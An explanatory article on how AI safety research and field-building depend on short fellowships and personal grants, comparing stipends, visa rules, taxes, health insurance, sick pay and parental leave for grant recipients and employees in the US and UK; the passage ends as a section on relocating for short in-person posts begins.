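# Short-term and project-based work in AI safety: who can afford it, and how access could be widened

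## How AI safety came to rely on short grants and fellowships

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from systems that act against their designers' intentions or from people who misuse them. Much of this work happens outside ordinary jobs, on personal grants lasting some months, in fellowships (fixed-term programmes with a mentor and often a living allowance, called a stipend) and in organisations with a handful of staff. The same is true of field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and supporting them there through courses, fellowships, local groups and career advice. Grants and fellowships often lack the paid leave, pension, insurance and line manager that usually come with a professional job, which affects who can afford to take one.

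This example of how an early career in AI safety can unfold follows an invented person, but the programmes, dates and sums are real. A software engineer in Warsaw takes an evening course on AI risk in the autumn of 2025. In February 2026 she joins SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of remote work. Participants choose to give between 5 and 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. SPAR has not paid its mentees in the past, so she keeps her job and does the research at night. By 6 September she has applied to MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. She receives an offer in November and resigns from her job.

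The fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists pay of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, plus housing, travel and weekday lunches and dinners. A fellow whose mentor endorses her project might then get a six-month extension at the MATS rate of $7,680 a month, which would take her to October. When that funding ends, she might have a paper in draft, no employer, and a pending application to a fund that makes personal grants. If the fund approves it, she becomes an independent researcher, a person who does research on a grant without an employer, and some months later she starts on the next application.

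She has spent about twenty months in AI safety, from her first SPAR meeting to the end of the extension. In that time she has received $65,280, all of it in the last nine months, and nobody in the field has employed her.

### Who pays for what

The legal form of the work matters more than its title because it determines who pays. An employee has a contract with an organisation that pays a salary and, depending on the country, contributes to insurance and a pension. A contractor is self-employed, so the client pays an agreed rate and most employment protection does not apply. A typical field-building example is the *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* role at Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, which is remote and part-time and pays $25 to $45 an hour. A grant recipient gets a sum from a funder for a project and has to cover everything else from it. A fellow gets a stipend, usually without an employment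 contract, from the organisation that runs the programme, which is funded by donations or, at Anthropic and OpenAI, by the AI company's own budget. A volunteer is unpaid and must rely on savings, a partner, parents or another job.

Project-based work is paid work for one project or one fixed term, with no promise of more when it ends. Contractors, grant recipients, paid fellows and employees on fixed-term contracts all do it.

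In practice the forms overlap. MATS tells its fellows to treat the stipend as a private grant from a non-profit to an individual, for independent research and attendance at an educational seminar, with tax depending on the rules of the country where each fellow lives. On paper, a MATS fellow is therefore close to a grant recipient who also gets a cohort and a desk. SPAR called itself a "volunteer research program" in 2024 and now calls itself a research fellowship, without obviously changing its substance. As late as April 2025, it told applicants that mentees received no compensation.

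Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts several of these programmes, has a *Visiting Fellowship* that covers housing, travel and meals for three to six months. It includes no stipend, on the assumption that visitors already work full-time on AI safety and are paid by someone else. Applicants for whom money is an obstacle can say so, and Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help them look for funding. Counts of "fellows" can therefore include both people who receive $3,850 a week and people who receive no stipend.

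### From personal grants to cohorts

When funders began paying individuals for AI safety work, there were few employers to apply to. Of the 70 technical AI safety groups on a 2025 list, only 13 date from before 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good), took applications from individuals as well as organisations. It could pay one person directly for some months of research or preparatory study, without going through a university or company. Individual grants were an obvious choice for a young field with more willing people than jobs.

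AI Safety Camp, which first ran in 2018, used a cheaper method, in which volunteers form teams around a project and work on it for a few months. Its cost depends on who works unpaid, and the organisers themselves drew no income for running the ninth edition, which had 150 participants. In a later funding appeal, AI Safety Camp argued that back pay would be reasonable "to maintain our personal runways", meaning the number of months a person can live on savings.

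By its eleventh edition, which AI Safety Camp announced for January to April 2026, the camp ran online. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects at ten hours a week. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, told donors that the camp could run 25 projects with $40,000, or run 40 and cover stipends with $300,000. Donors gave $45,115. At the lower budget, each team project costs $1,600, the same amount MATS pays one fellow for one week. When AI Safety Camp recruited project leaders for that edition, it had no money for stipends and warned them that any grant it received would go only to participants in low-income countries.

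MATS began in 2021 and combined a cohort, a mentor, a stipend, housing and an end date, a format that later programmes copied or arrived at independently. It reports 631 alumni. In 2026 MATS added a third yearly intake, in autumn, which is shorter and pays less than the other two, at ten weeks and $5,000 a month. By then AI companies were running or planning fellowships too. Anthropic introduced its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot in April.

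Unpaid fellowships also grew. According to Kairos, SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. The following spring, SPAR offered more than 130 projects and described the round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

### How much of the field this is

According to the best-known estimate, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The comparable figure for 2022 was 400. According to a projection from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships within the year.

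The staff figure is the number of people in post at one time, while the fellowship figure is the number who pass through in a year, so together they don't mean that there are two trainees for every job. If every fellowship place lasted three months at full-time hours, 2,000 to 2,500 places would supply 500 to 625 person-years of work, roughly as much as the technical staff. But many places are part-time, which lowers the total. A SPAR mentee who gives ten hours a week for three months supplies about a sixteenth of a working year. Fellowships of four or five months, and extensions, raise the total. There is no good way to calculate the net effect from public figures, and somebody who does an unpaid spring project and a paid autumn fellowship may well be counted twice.

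Both numbers are also uncertain. The staff estimate comes from searching for organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety and guessing each one's headcount from its website. It leaves out university researchers who do the same work under another name, and at least one academic in the field thinks this omission outweighs everything else. The estimate also overcounts in places. It includes 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks in question, and its technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The fellowship projection was published without the underlying count and omits governance fellowships, which might add several hundred people a year.

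The list shows fairly well how small the employers are. Thirty-nine of the 70 technical entries have five full-time staff or fewer, although some of those are teams inside a university or a large company. The list includes hardly anyone on a personal grant, and it doesn't record who has a permanent contract and who has temporary funding. No published census of the field separates stable work from temporary work either, so although short programmes are clearly a major route through AI safety, nobody knows what share of the total work they account for.

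### What the programmes offer now

Programmes run on annual or semi-annual cycles with short application windows, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines. Someone who misses a September deadline may wait months for the next one and needs money to live on in the meantime.

The terms below come mostly from the organisations themselves. OpenAI's announcement mentions a monthly stipend but not the amount; the weekly figure and the visa rules come from *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The figures for Constellation's main paid programme, the *Astra Fellowship*, are for the cohort that started in January 2026, and Anthropic's are for the May and July 2026 cohorts.

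| Programme | Length and hours | Pay | Place | Visa support | Benefits and other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week; possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $1,600 a week; $7,680 a month in the extension | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | J-1 visa for the US; none for London | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, 40 hours a week; possible extension | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | None; fellows need their own work authorisation | "Benefits", which vary by country; compute |
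| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, full-time | $3,850 a week | Berkeley or remote | Accepts J-1 and F-1 holders with permission to work; others case by case | Compute and API credits; benefits on the application form |
| Constellation, Astra | 5 months, full-time | $8,400 a month | Berkeley; a London base for fellows in the UK | J-1, and F-1 with work permission | Travel budget of $2,000; help with finding a post |
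| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months, flexible hours | None | Berkeley | Guidance | Housing, travel, weekday meals |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week | None as of April 2025 | Remote | Not needed | Mentoring |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 3 months, about 10 hours a week | None at recruitment | Online | Not needed | A project team |

The company fellowships pay about twice as much as Astra, which pays a little over $1,900 a week, and more than twice the MATS stipend, though MATS adds housing. They are also harder to join from abroad. Anthropic takes only people who can already work in the US, the UK or Canada and who are in that country during the programme. The engineer in Warsaw could not accept a place there unless she got work authorisation herself. MATS could get her to Berkeley on a J-1 visa, but it offers no visa support for London. The only programmes she could join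 without moving are the two that are unpaid under their most recent stated terms.

In the table, only Anthropic states explicitly that fellows get benefits roughly like an employee's, and the only detail it gives is that they vary by country.

### The case for working this way

Plenty of people in the field have a decent argument for a decentralised model, in which many small organisations, fellowships and individually funded people do the work instead of a few large employers. They would disagree that the reliance on short grants and fellowships is a failure to create proper jobs.

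The first reason for relying on short grants and fellowships is speed, since a funder can support a fellow for a few months without committing to the years of salary that a permanent post requires. Kairos says it favours programmes that can grow flexibly with public interest, so that the field can absorb large numbers of people quickly. There is reasonably good evidence that such programmes can expand this way. Anthropic's programme grew from a pilot for 10 to 15 people to more than 200 participants in under two years, and MATS opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations with its first autumn cohort. Technical staff numbers, by comparison, have grown by about 21% a year. The difference is partly because fellows leave, and it is much easier to admit 200 people in succession than to keep them all on.

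Short-term funding also lets funders find out inexpensively whether a person or an idea is promising. For example, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean relate in a testimonial for Constellation that they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through the Astra fellowship, that the scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, and that they then co-founded the AI Futures Project. A large employer could have hired the same people, but it would have had to believe in the scenario before anyone had written it.

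AI Standards Lab, Ariel Gil's organisation, is a smaller example of the same kind. It started as a volunteer project at AI Safety Camp. In a statement for the camp's funding appeal, Gil guessed that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that European AI standards would be a good deal weaker. He also described the intended model, in which volunteers start projects, some fail, and those with early results find it easier to raise money. Both stories are testimonials that the programmes chose to publish, and neither indicates how many projects failed. The word "cheap" is a more serious problem. Twenty-five projects cost $40,000 because the participants worked unpaid. The test is cheap for the funder, but participants give up three months of evenings, which is easy for a student with family money and hard for somebody with a second job or a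 baby.

These programmes also differ from academia in admitting people without formal credentials. A university research post normally requires a doctorate, whereas Anthropic requires no PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. MATS takes applicants from the age of 18 and does not ask for a background in AI safety, and many SPAR mentees have never done research. The remote programmes also reach people outside the field's two main hubs. Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising page, credits the camp with widening the field's geographic and demographic reach. SPAR's presence in 55 countries makes the geographic claim plausible, but the demographic claim needs separate evidence.

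Fellowships that don't formally require credentials can still be hard to get into, however. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to one unpublished tally. With so few places, an applicant without a degree or a paper needs some other proof of ability. Unpaid research is the most readily available kind, so it may have become an informal requirement for these applicants.

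The last argument concerns independence, which probably matters most to the field's critics of the AI industry. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are also among the largest employers of people who study their dangers. A researcher on a personal grant can publish an awkward finding about any of these companies without risking their salary. This is a strong argument for personal grants and for non-profits with their own donors, but it applies only partly to fellowships. MATS fellows may have mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Several of Astra's mentors take part through fellowships that their companies run with Constellation. Constellation's Berkeley building houses fellows from Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a good deal of this decentralised model is concentrated in one place.

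AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that fit the company's research priorities, and over 35% of past fellows have joined it. OpenAI calls its fellowship a programme for independent research, but fellows get no access to internal systems, so they can study only what the company makes available to outsiders. TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* connects the programme with the break-up of OpenAI's in-house safety teams and questions whether outside fellows can replace them. A fellow who depends on the company for the stipend, the mentor and perhaps the next job has much less freedom to embarrass it than a grant recipient, and sees less of its systems than an employee would.

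## What an employer pays for and a grant recipient must buy

A $50,000 salary is worth more than a $50,000 grant, because the employer usually spends well over $50,000 once it has paid for payroll tax, health insurance and often a pension. The employee also gets some protection if they fall ill or lose the job. A grant recipient has to buy these things out of the grant or do without them. The cost varies by country, and in the United States it also varies a great deal with the recipient's health and family.

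### Payroll tax and pensions

American employees and their employers each pay 7.65% of wages towards Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, and Medicare, which mainly insures older people. A self-employed person pays both halves, or 15.3%, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Social Security Changes*. The rate applies to 92.35% of earnings, so the tax is a little less than double what an employee pays. Self-employed people can also deduct the employer's half when calculating their income tax, as the IRS explains in *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*. They have no employer to withhold the tax, so they may have to send estimated payments every quarter.

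In return for the extra tax, self-employed earnings count towards Social Security, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Self-Employment Taxes*. Each $1,890 earned in 2026 brings one credit, up to four a year, so a year on a $50,000 grant earns as many credits as a year in a job. Most people need 40 credits for a retirement pension. But the recipient loses any workplace pension. US federal law doesn't require employers to contribute to one, but many do, while a grant recipient who opens a retirement account has to make all the contributions.

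In the United Kingdom, by contrast, self-employed people pay less National Insurance than employees. An employee pays 8% on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270, while a self-employed person pays 6% on the same band, which is about £550 a year less on £40,000. The funder also saves £5,250 at that level, because self-employment doesn't incur the employer's contribution of 15% of pay above £5,000.

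A British grant recipient loses the employer's pension contribution. Employers of every size must enrol most staff who are at least 22 and earn over £10,000 in a pension, and must pay in at least 3% of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270. That comes to about £1,010 a year on a £40,000 salary. The recipient has slightly more to spend than an employee on the same sum, but will have a smaller pension.

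### Health insurance

The National Health Service treats UK residents whether or not they have an employer, so grant recipients there have little need to buy health insurance, the largest item on the American list.

In the US, the average premium for one person on an employer's health plan is $9,804 a year, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), which covers private and public employers with at least ten workers. On average, the worker pays $1,672 of that and the employer pays $8,132. A grant recipient does not get this employer contribution. Some recipients can join a spouse's plan and some are still on a parent's, though a parent's cover ends at 26, as Wise (2022) notes in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*.

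Most of the others buy a plan on the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up. Plans range from bronze, with low premiums and high charges for treatment, through silver and gold to platinum, with high premiums and low charges. Insurers cannot charge a sick person more than a healthy one for the same plan, but they can charge older people more. In Alameda County, which includes Berkeley, the cheapest silver plan costs $510 a month at age 25 and $649 at age 40, according to the preliminary rates in Covered California's *Qualified Health Plan 2026 Regional Rates by County* (2025).

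A federal subsidy lowers the price for people on middling incomes. It limits what a person must pay for the benchmark plan, the second-cheapest silver plan in their area, to a share of their income. That share is at most about 10%, and only people with incomes below four times the federal poverty level, or about $62,600 for one person in 2026, qualify (Luhby, 2026, *The ACA’s enhanced subsidies have expired. Here’s what you need to know*). More generous subsidies, which also helped people with incomes above that limit, expired at the end of 2025.

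Somebody whose income is a dollar over the line now pays full price. The benchmark plan for a 40-year-old averages $625 a month nationally, but the state averages in KFF's *Average Monthly Marketplace Premiums by Metal Tier* range from $401 in New Hampshire to $1,299 in Vermont. Crossing the line makes no difference to a 40-year-old in New Hampshire, where the plan costs less than 10% of income, but it adds about $9,350 a year to the premium in Vermont.

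This is awkward for people on grants, whose income arrives in lumps. Most people take the subsidy in advance, based on an estimate of the year's income, and settle the difference on their tax return. Until recently, many people who guessed too low had to repay only up to a limit. Gaba warns in *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0* that this limit is gone. A researcher who expected $50,000 and then receives a second grant in December might have to repay the whole year's subsidy.

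Marketplace premiums will rise by an average of 13% in 2027, according to Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026). From 2027, most immigrants other than permanent residents and a few named groups will also be ineligible for the subsidy, according to The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026). A fellow in Berkeley on a J-1 visa, such as the engineer from Warsaw, is in none of those groups and would pay full price for a marketplace plan.

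### Illness, disability and losing the job

Grants come closest to matching employment on sick pay. A recipient who has already been paid keeps the money during two weeks of flu and loses only working time. A contractor paid by the hour loses income from the first day. At $35 an hour, the middle of the range Kairos advertises, missing a 20-hour week costs the contractor $700.

US federal law doesn't require private employers to give paid sick leave, though some states do, and California requires at least five days a year. British employers must pay Statutory Sick Pay for up to 28 weeks. Since April 2026 it has been paid from the first day of illness, at £123.25 a week or 80% of normal earnings, whichever is lower. Self-employed people don't get it, but they can claim Employment and Support Allowance if they have enough National Insurance contributions.

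An illness of several months is harder to cover. Social Security pays disability benefits only to people whose condition will keep them from substantial work for at least a year or is likely to be fatal, and normally only after a five-month wait. Claimants also need enough work credits for their age, so someone who has mostly studied or volunteered may not qualify.

Wise suggests short-term disability insurance, which replaces income for roughly one to six months. She points out that most policies cover pregnancy only if they began before it. Chronic illness raises a similar problem, because insurers selling individual disability policies can generally ask about health, exclude an existing condition or refuse the applicant. Employees often get this cover through a group policy with few medical questions. Grant recipients who are most likely to need disability insurance may therefore be unable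 to buy it, however large their grant.

Grant recipients normally have no unemployment insurance to claim when a grant ends, because no employer has paid into it for them. An American employee who loses their job through no fault of their own can usually claim a state benefit, which in California pays up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks.

The rules in Britain are much the same. National Insurance contributions that people pay while self-employed generally don't count towards contribution-based Jobseeker's Allowance. People with savings above £16,000 can't claim Universal Credit, the means-tested alternative, and a careful grant recipient may well have saved that much to cover a gap in funding.

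### A $50,000 salary against a $50,000 grant

To see what this adds up to, take a single US citizen of 25 in Berkeley who can have either a $50,000 salary or a $50,000 grant for the whole of 2026. The assumptions for the salary are:

- The employer offers a health plan, and the employee pays the national average of $1,672 for it out of untaxed pay.
- There is no other income, and state taxes are left out.

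For the grant, the assumptions are:

- The tax authority treats the grant as self-employment income, and the recipient has no work expenses.
- The recipient deducts half of the self-employment tax, the health premiums, and the 20% of qualifying income that federal law lets many self-employed people deduct.
- The recipient takes the marketplace subsidy at 2026 rates.

Both versions use 2026 income tax rates and the standard deduction of $16,100, as listed in Tax47's *Self-Employment Tax 2026*.

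On the salary, payroll tax is $3,697 and income tax is $3,619, which leaves $41,010 after the insurance contribution. On the grant, self-employment tax is $7,065. The cheapest bronze plan costs $405 a month, or about $2,190 for the year after the subsidy. Deductions lower the income tax to about $2,460. That leaves $38,290, which is $2,720 less than the salary leaves.

If the same person would stay on a parent's plan with either the job or the grant, the gap is only about $2,090.

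Suppose this person has a chronic illness, and the specialist who treats it accepts only the employer's plan and Blue Shield's PPO, a type of plan with a wider choice of doctors. Blue Shield's gold PPO costs $802 a month. The subsidy is based on the benchmark plan, which costs $571, so the recipient pays the difference, which brings the bill to about $6,250 a year. The grant now leaves $34,620, which is $6,390 less than the salary.

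| Situation at age 25 | Left from the salary | Left from the grant | Gap | Grant that would match the salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, on a parent's plan | $42,360 | $40,270 | $2,090 | $52,700 |
| Healthy, cheapest bronze plan | $41,010 | $38,290 | $2,720 | $54,200 |
| Chronic illness, Blue Shield gold PPO | $41,010 | $34,620 | $6,390 | $59,800 |

If doctors at Kaiser, a cheaper insurer with its own hospitals, could treat the illness, a platinum plan at $620 a month would reduce the gap to about $4,700. Both figures leave out what the patient pays for treatment. The average deductible on the marketplaces, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to cover most services, is $3,786 in 2026, according to CSG Actuarial's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment*. The average in employer plans that have a deductible is $1,955. Someone with an expensive illness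 probably pays the full deductible every year, while a healthy person may never pay it.

An employer's health plan charges employees the same contribution whether they are well or ill. Grant recipients choose and pay for their own level of cover, so the same grant leaves those who need more cover with less to live on.

A single parent on $50,000 in California can usually get a child onto Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance, whether the money comes as a salary or a grant, so a child need not add much to what the grant must cover. A family adds more at higher incomes. Employers pay on average $20,832 of the $28,303 premium for a family. A household of four loses the marketplace subsidy at about $128,600, and above that a grant has to replace the employer's contribution in full. An experienced researcher with children is therefore much more expensive to move from a job to a grant than a recent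 graduate, unless a partner's employer insures the whole family.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the grant is self-employment income. Some American fellowships count as taxable income but not as earnings from work. Their recipients do not owe self-employment tax on them, but they also do not earn Social Security credits or qualify for self-employment deductions.

### What grant recipients said in 2022

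In *Grantees*, an August 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wagner (2022) asked people on grants how they managed all this. A friend had been urging him to apply for a grant and become a full-time researcher. He found the idea tempting and slightly insane, and wanted to know whether it was viable for someone in mid-career who might raise a family.

Steven Byrnes, who was living on grants in the US, replied that grant income was considerably worse for him than the same amount of salary, even before counting benefits. He paid for his own disability insurance, retirement accounts and marketplace health plan. He once received 26 months of pay in one calendar year, and avoided what he called a catastrophe by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it. Subsidy repayments now have no limit, so receiving that much in one year would be even riskier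 today for someone who doesn't know about accrual accounting.

A commenter called River agreed that a $50,000 grant is worse than a $50,000 salary, but argued that the salary should be compared with a grant equal to the employer's total cost, which River guessed was $75,000 to $100,000. River would prefer that grant, because recipients can choose their own benefits and, for example, skip life insurance if they have no dependents.

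The principle is right, but the figures look too high for a single person. In the example above, the employer's payroll tax and health contribution bring the cost of the job to about $61,800, and a 4% pension contribution would bring it to $63,800. The cost reaches about $76,000 only with family insurance. A grant of $63,800 would leave the healthy 25-year-old clearly better off than the job, after paying the same 4% into a pension. The person with the chronic illness would be only about $1,600 ahead, and that would have to cover disability insurance and everything else, so River's flexibility is worth most to people who have little to insure.

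It also matters whether funders pay the larger sum. Ben Williamson, who had received three grants from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, thought its offers were generous, partly to cover pensions, insurance and tax. He guessed that the fund's managers would readily add 10% to 20% if it made a difference to the recipient's work. On a $50,000 grant, a healthy person needs about 8% more to match the salary, and the person with the chronic illness needs about 20% more, excluding pension contributions. If Williamson guessed right, that margin would cover the healthy person, but the person with the chronic illness would use all of it and have to ask for more, probably explaining why.

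Other replies came from countries where grants may be exempt from tax. Gavin Taylor, in Brazil, consulted a tax lawyer, who concluded that his grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was exempt because he wasn't providing a service in return. Linda Linsefors wrote that Sweden has a similar exemption if the funder pays the grant as a lump sum. Jay Bailey then checked the Australian rules and found that the exemption there covers only full-time students, so he would owe tax on a grant for studying independently.

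Where the tax exemption applies, a grant can easily leave the recipient with more take-home pay than a salary of the same size. But social insurance often depends on contributions from taxed income, so someone on an untaxed grant may build up no pension or sickness benefit.

The respondents were a handful of volunteers on a forum, and grants had worked for most of them. People who did Wagner's calculations and kept their jobs had little reason to reply.

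### When a small employer offers no more

A job doesn't guarantee these benefits either. Several US insurance rules exempt small employers:

- **Health insurance:** federal law penalises employers for not offering it only if they have at least 50 full-time workers or the equivalent.
- **Keeping the plan after leaving:** the federal right to stay on a former employer's plan, at one's own expense, generally applies from 20 employees. Some states, including California, extend it to smaller firms.
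- **Unemployment insurance:** federal law lets states leave out charities with fewer than four employees, although some states include them.

British employers have no such exemption from pension enrolment or Statutory Sick Pay.

Most of the technical AI safety groups on the 2025 list are small enough for these exemptions to matter. An independent American charity with five staff has no legal duty to provide health insurance.

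No published survey shows how many AI safety groups offer health benefits. Among all US employers with at least ten workers, 67% offer them, compared with 98% of those with 200 to 999. The KFF survey behind these figures excludes firms with fewer than ten workers, which would include many AI safety groups. Many employees of small firms buy insurance through the marketplaces. About 48% of adults who buy their own insurance work for a business with fewer than 25 workers, own a small business or are self-employed, according to KFF data in Insurance Business' *ACA premiums are rising again in 2027*.

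Health insurance from small firms tends to suit single people better than parents. Of the workers covered by firms with 10 to 199 staff, 29% pay nothing for their own cover, compared with 5% at larger firms. But workers at the smaller firms pay an average of $9,687 a year for family cover, and nearly a third pay $12,000 or more. The average at larger firms is $6,840. A small charity could therefore truthfully advertise free health insurance and still be a poor prospect for an applicant with two children.

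If the $50,000 job in the example came from an organisation with no health plan, it would lose most of its advantage over the grant. The healthy 25-year-old would buy the same bronze plan on the marketplace and finish the year with about $1,080 more than on the grant. The person who needs the gold PPO would finish with nearly the same amount either way, a difference of less than $20, because a self-employed person can deduct the premiums and this employee could not. The job would still provide sick leave in California, and usually eligibility for unemployment benefit when it ended.

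## Parental leave, childcare and moving for short posts

Parental leave is harder to replace with a bigger grant than health insurance is, because an employee on leave usually has a post to come back to and colleagues who keep the work going, as well as some income. Laws tie much of this to continuous employment with the same employer, and often to the employer's size. A right to return is of little use if the employer can't hold the post open, which is harder for an organisation of four people than for one of four hundred. AI safety has many very small employers and many people who change posts within a year, so much of its workforce probably falls outside these rules.

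### Who qualifies for leave

US federal law gives eligible employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave for a new child. The employer must continue any group health insurance and give the employee the same or an equivalent job afterwards. Employees qualify if they have worked for the employer for twelve months, including at least 1,250 hours in the past year, and the employer has at least 50 staff within 75 miles of their worksite (U.S. Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #28*, 2025). Most AI safety groups are far below that size, so their staff are covered only if the group is part of a university or a large company.

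California has separate rules for parental leave and for pay during that leave. An employer with at least five staff must give up to four months' leave to an employee who cannot work because of pregnancy or childbirth, however recently she joined. Either parent can then take twelve weeks to bond with the child, but only after a year in the job and 1,250 hours of work, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Leave for Pregnancy Disability and Child Bonding*.

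A state insurance scheme, which employees fund through payroll deductions, pays for California's family leave. It replaces 70% to 90% of earlier wages, up to $1,765 a week, for up to eight weeks of bonding with a new child, according to *Paid Family Leave Benefit Payment Amounts* from the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the scheme. Before that, a woman who gives birth can usually claim disability benefit at the same weekly rate for up to four weeks before the due date and six to eight weeks after the birth. These payments do not depend on the employer's size or the worker's length of service, but they do not protect the worker's job, according to EDD's *Paid Family Leave Overview* (2026).

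In the UK, all employees can take up to 52 weeks of maternity leave, however recently they started the job. But to get Statutory Maternity Pay, an employee must have worked for the same employer for at least 26 weeks by the fifteenth week before the baby is due, according to the government's guide *Maternity pay and leave*. Those periods add up to about 41 weeks, slightly longer than a pregnancy, so in practice she must have started the job before she conceived. The charity Working Families warns in *Statutory Maternity Pay* that women who change jobs while pregnant are unlikely to qualify.

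Women who don't qualify and self-employed women can often claim Maternity Allowance from the state instead. It pays up to £194.32 a week for 39 weeks. A self-employed woman gets the full rate if she has been registered with the tax authority for 26 of the 66 weeks before the due date and has paid 13 weekly National Insurance contributions of £3.65, according to the government's guide *Maternity Allowance*. She can pay missing contributions after she applies, so paying all 13, a total of £47.45, can raise her weekly payment from £27 to £194.32.

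Fathers on grants have no equivalent of Maternity Allowance. Since April 2026, British employees have been able to take paternity leave from their first day in a job, as LITRG's *Parental pay information employers* notes, but grant recipients who are not employees do not have this right.

### A baby due in month eight of a grant

Suppose an independent researcher has a grant for the whole of 2026, worth $50,000 in California or £40,000 in London, and her baby is due on 24 August. On 1 January she is about six weeks pregnant, so she probably applied for the grant before she knew. The table compares what she could claim with what an employee with the same pay and due date could claim. The California totals assume 18 weeks of benefit, from four weeks before the birth to 14 weeks after.

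| Situation | Maternity pay or benefit | Right to return to the post |
|---|---|---|
| London, employee since early 2025 | About £10,570 over 39 weeks | Up to 52 weeks' leave |
| London, employee since 1 January 2026 | About £7,580 over 39 weeks | Up to 52 weeks' leave |
| London, registered as self-employed since 1 January 2026 | About £7,580 over 39 weeks | None |
| California, employee since 1 January 2026, at least five staff | About $15,600 | Pregnancy leave at once; bonding leave from January 2027 |
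| California, first year of self-employment, opted into state insurance | About $1,430 | None |
| California, self-employed for years at $50,000, opted in | About $15,600 | None |

In London, the woman hired in January and the grant recipient get the same benefit. The employee is about seven weeks of service short of qualifying for Statutory Maternity Pay, so she misses its best part, the first six weeks at 90% of earnings (Acas, *Eligibility for pay*). Her advantage over the grant recipient is that she can return to her job.

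The grant recipient's claim also depends on how she has treated the grant for tax. If she regarded it as an untaxed gift and never registered as self-employed, the grant may not entitle her to claim. She might still qualify through a job she left shortly before the grant, because 26 weeks of employment in the same 66-week period can count instead.

A new employee does surprisingly well in California. Three months' wages are enough to give her about $865 a week, because EDD bases the benefit on the highest-paid quarter of an earlier twelve-month period, which for a claim starting in July 2026 ends on 31 March. But if she takes her eight weeks of bonding leave straight after recovering from the birth, her employer has no legal duty to hold her job during those weeks, since she has not yet worked there a year. She could instead go back in October and take protected bonding leave in the new year.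 A four-person organisation would owe her no leave under either California rule.

Self-employed Californians get the state insurance only if they opt in. The 2026 premium is 8.84% of the net profit on the 2024 tax return, or $4,420 for someone who made $50,000, according to California EDD's *Self Employed Benefit Amounts*. Members must normally stay for two calendar years and can't claim in the first six months. For someone with a $50,000 profit, 18 weeks of benefit is worth far more than two years of premiums, so the scheme is a good deal for an established freelancer who is planning a child.

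California's elective coverage for self-employed people does very little for somebody on a first grant. Under the provision reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 708*, the state assumes an income of $4,600 a year until a person has filed a tax return for self-employment. That works out at about $80 a week. Applicants must also plan to stay self-employed in California for at least eight more quarters, which is hard to promise on a grant that lasts four quarters.

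None of this covers the grant itself. If the fund has already paid it, the researcher keeps £769 a week while she is away, so during the leave she may well have more cash than an employee on statutory pay. But if she stops for 18 weeks, she will have spent about £13,850 of the grant on weeks when she did no research, and by December she will have finished about 34 weeks of a 52-week project. A fund could let her finish late, but without extra money she would have 18 more weeks of work and no grant money to live on. Maternity Allowance for the weeks of leave comes to about £3,500, which equals four and a half weeks at her usual rate.

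An independent researcher's work also stops while she is on leave, unless she finds a substitute and pays them from her own grant. An employer can divide the work among colleagues or hire a replacement. When Alice Berger, a cancer geneticist, had her second child during her postdoc, her adviser assigned a technician to continue her experiments. He could do this because his laboratory had a technician to spare. Berger recalls that this helped a great deal in *Can we talk about doing science and raising children?*, an article from Fred Hutch, the Seattle cancer research centre where she later worked.

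If she needs her grant renewed by January and the fund takes about three months to decide, she has to apply in early October, six weeks after the birth. By then she can show just under seven months of work, while a rival whose grant began on the same day can show nine. She looks slow unless she mentions the baby. A sensible reviewer who knows about it could allow for this fairly small gap, but she would be relying on the fund's goodwill.

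An employer covered by federal leave law can't dismiss someone or deny her a promotion for taking leave, but a fund usually doesn't have to explain why it chose another applicant. Employees on fixed-term contracts are only partly better off than people applying to funds, because their right to return generally ends when the contract would have ended.

### Three months in Berkeley or London

People who already have children face a different problem. Many of the field's fellowships take place in person, far from the family's home, and most of these last too long to treat as a business trip but not long enough to justify moving the household.

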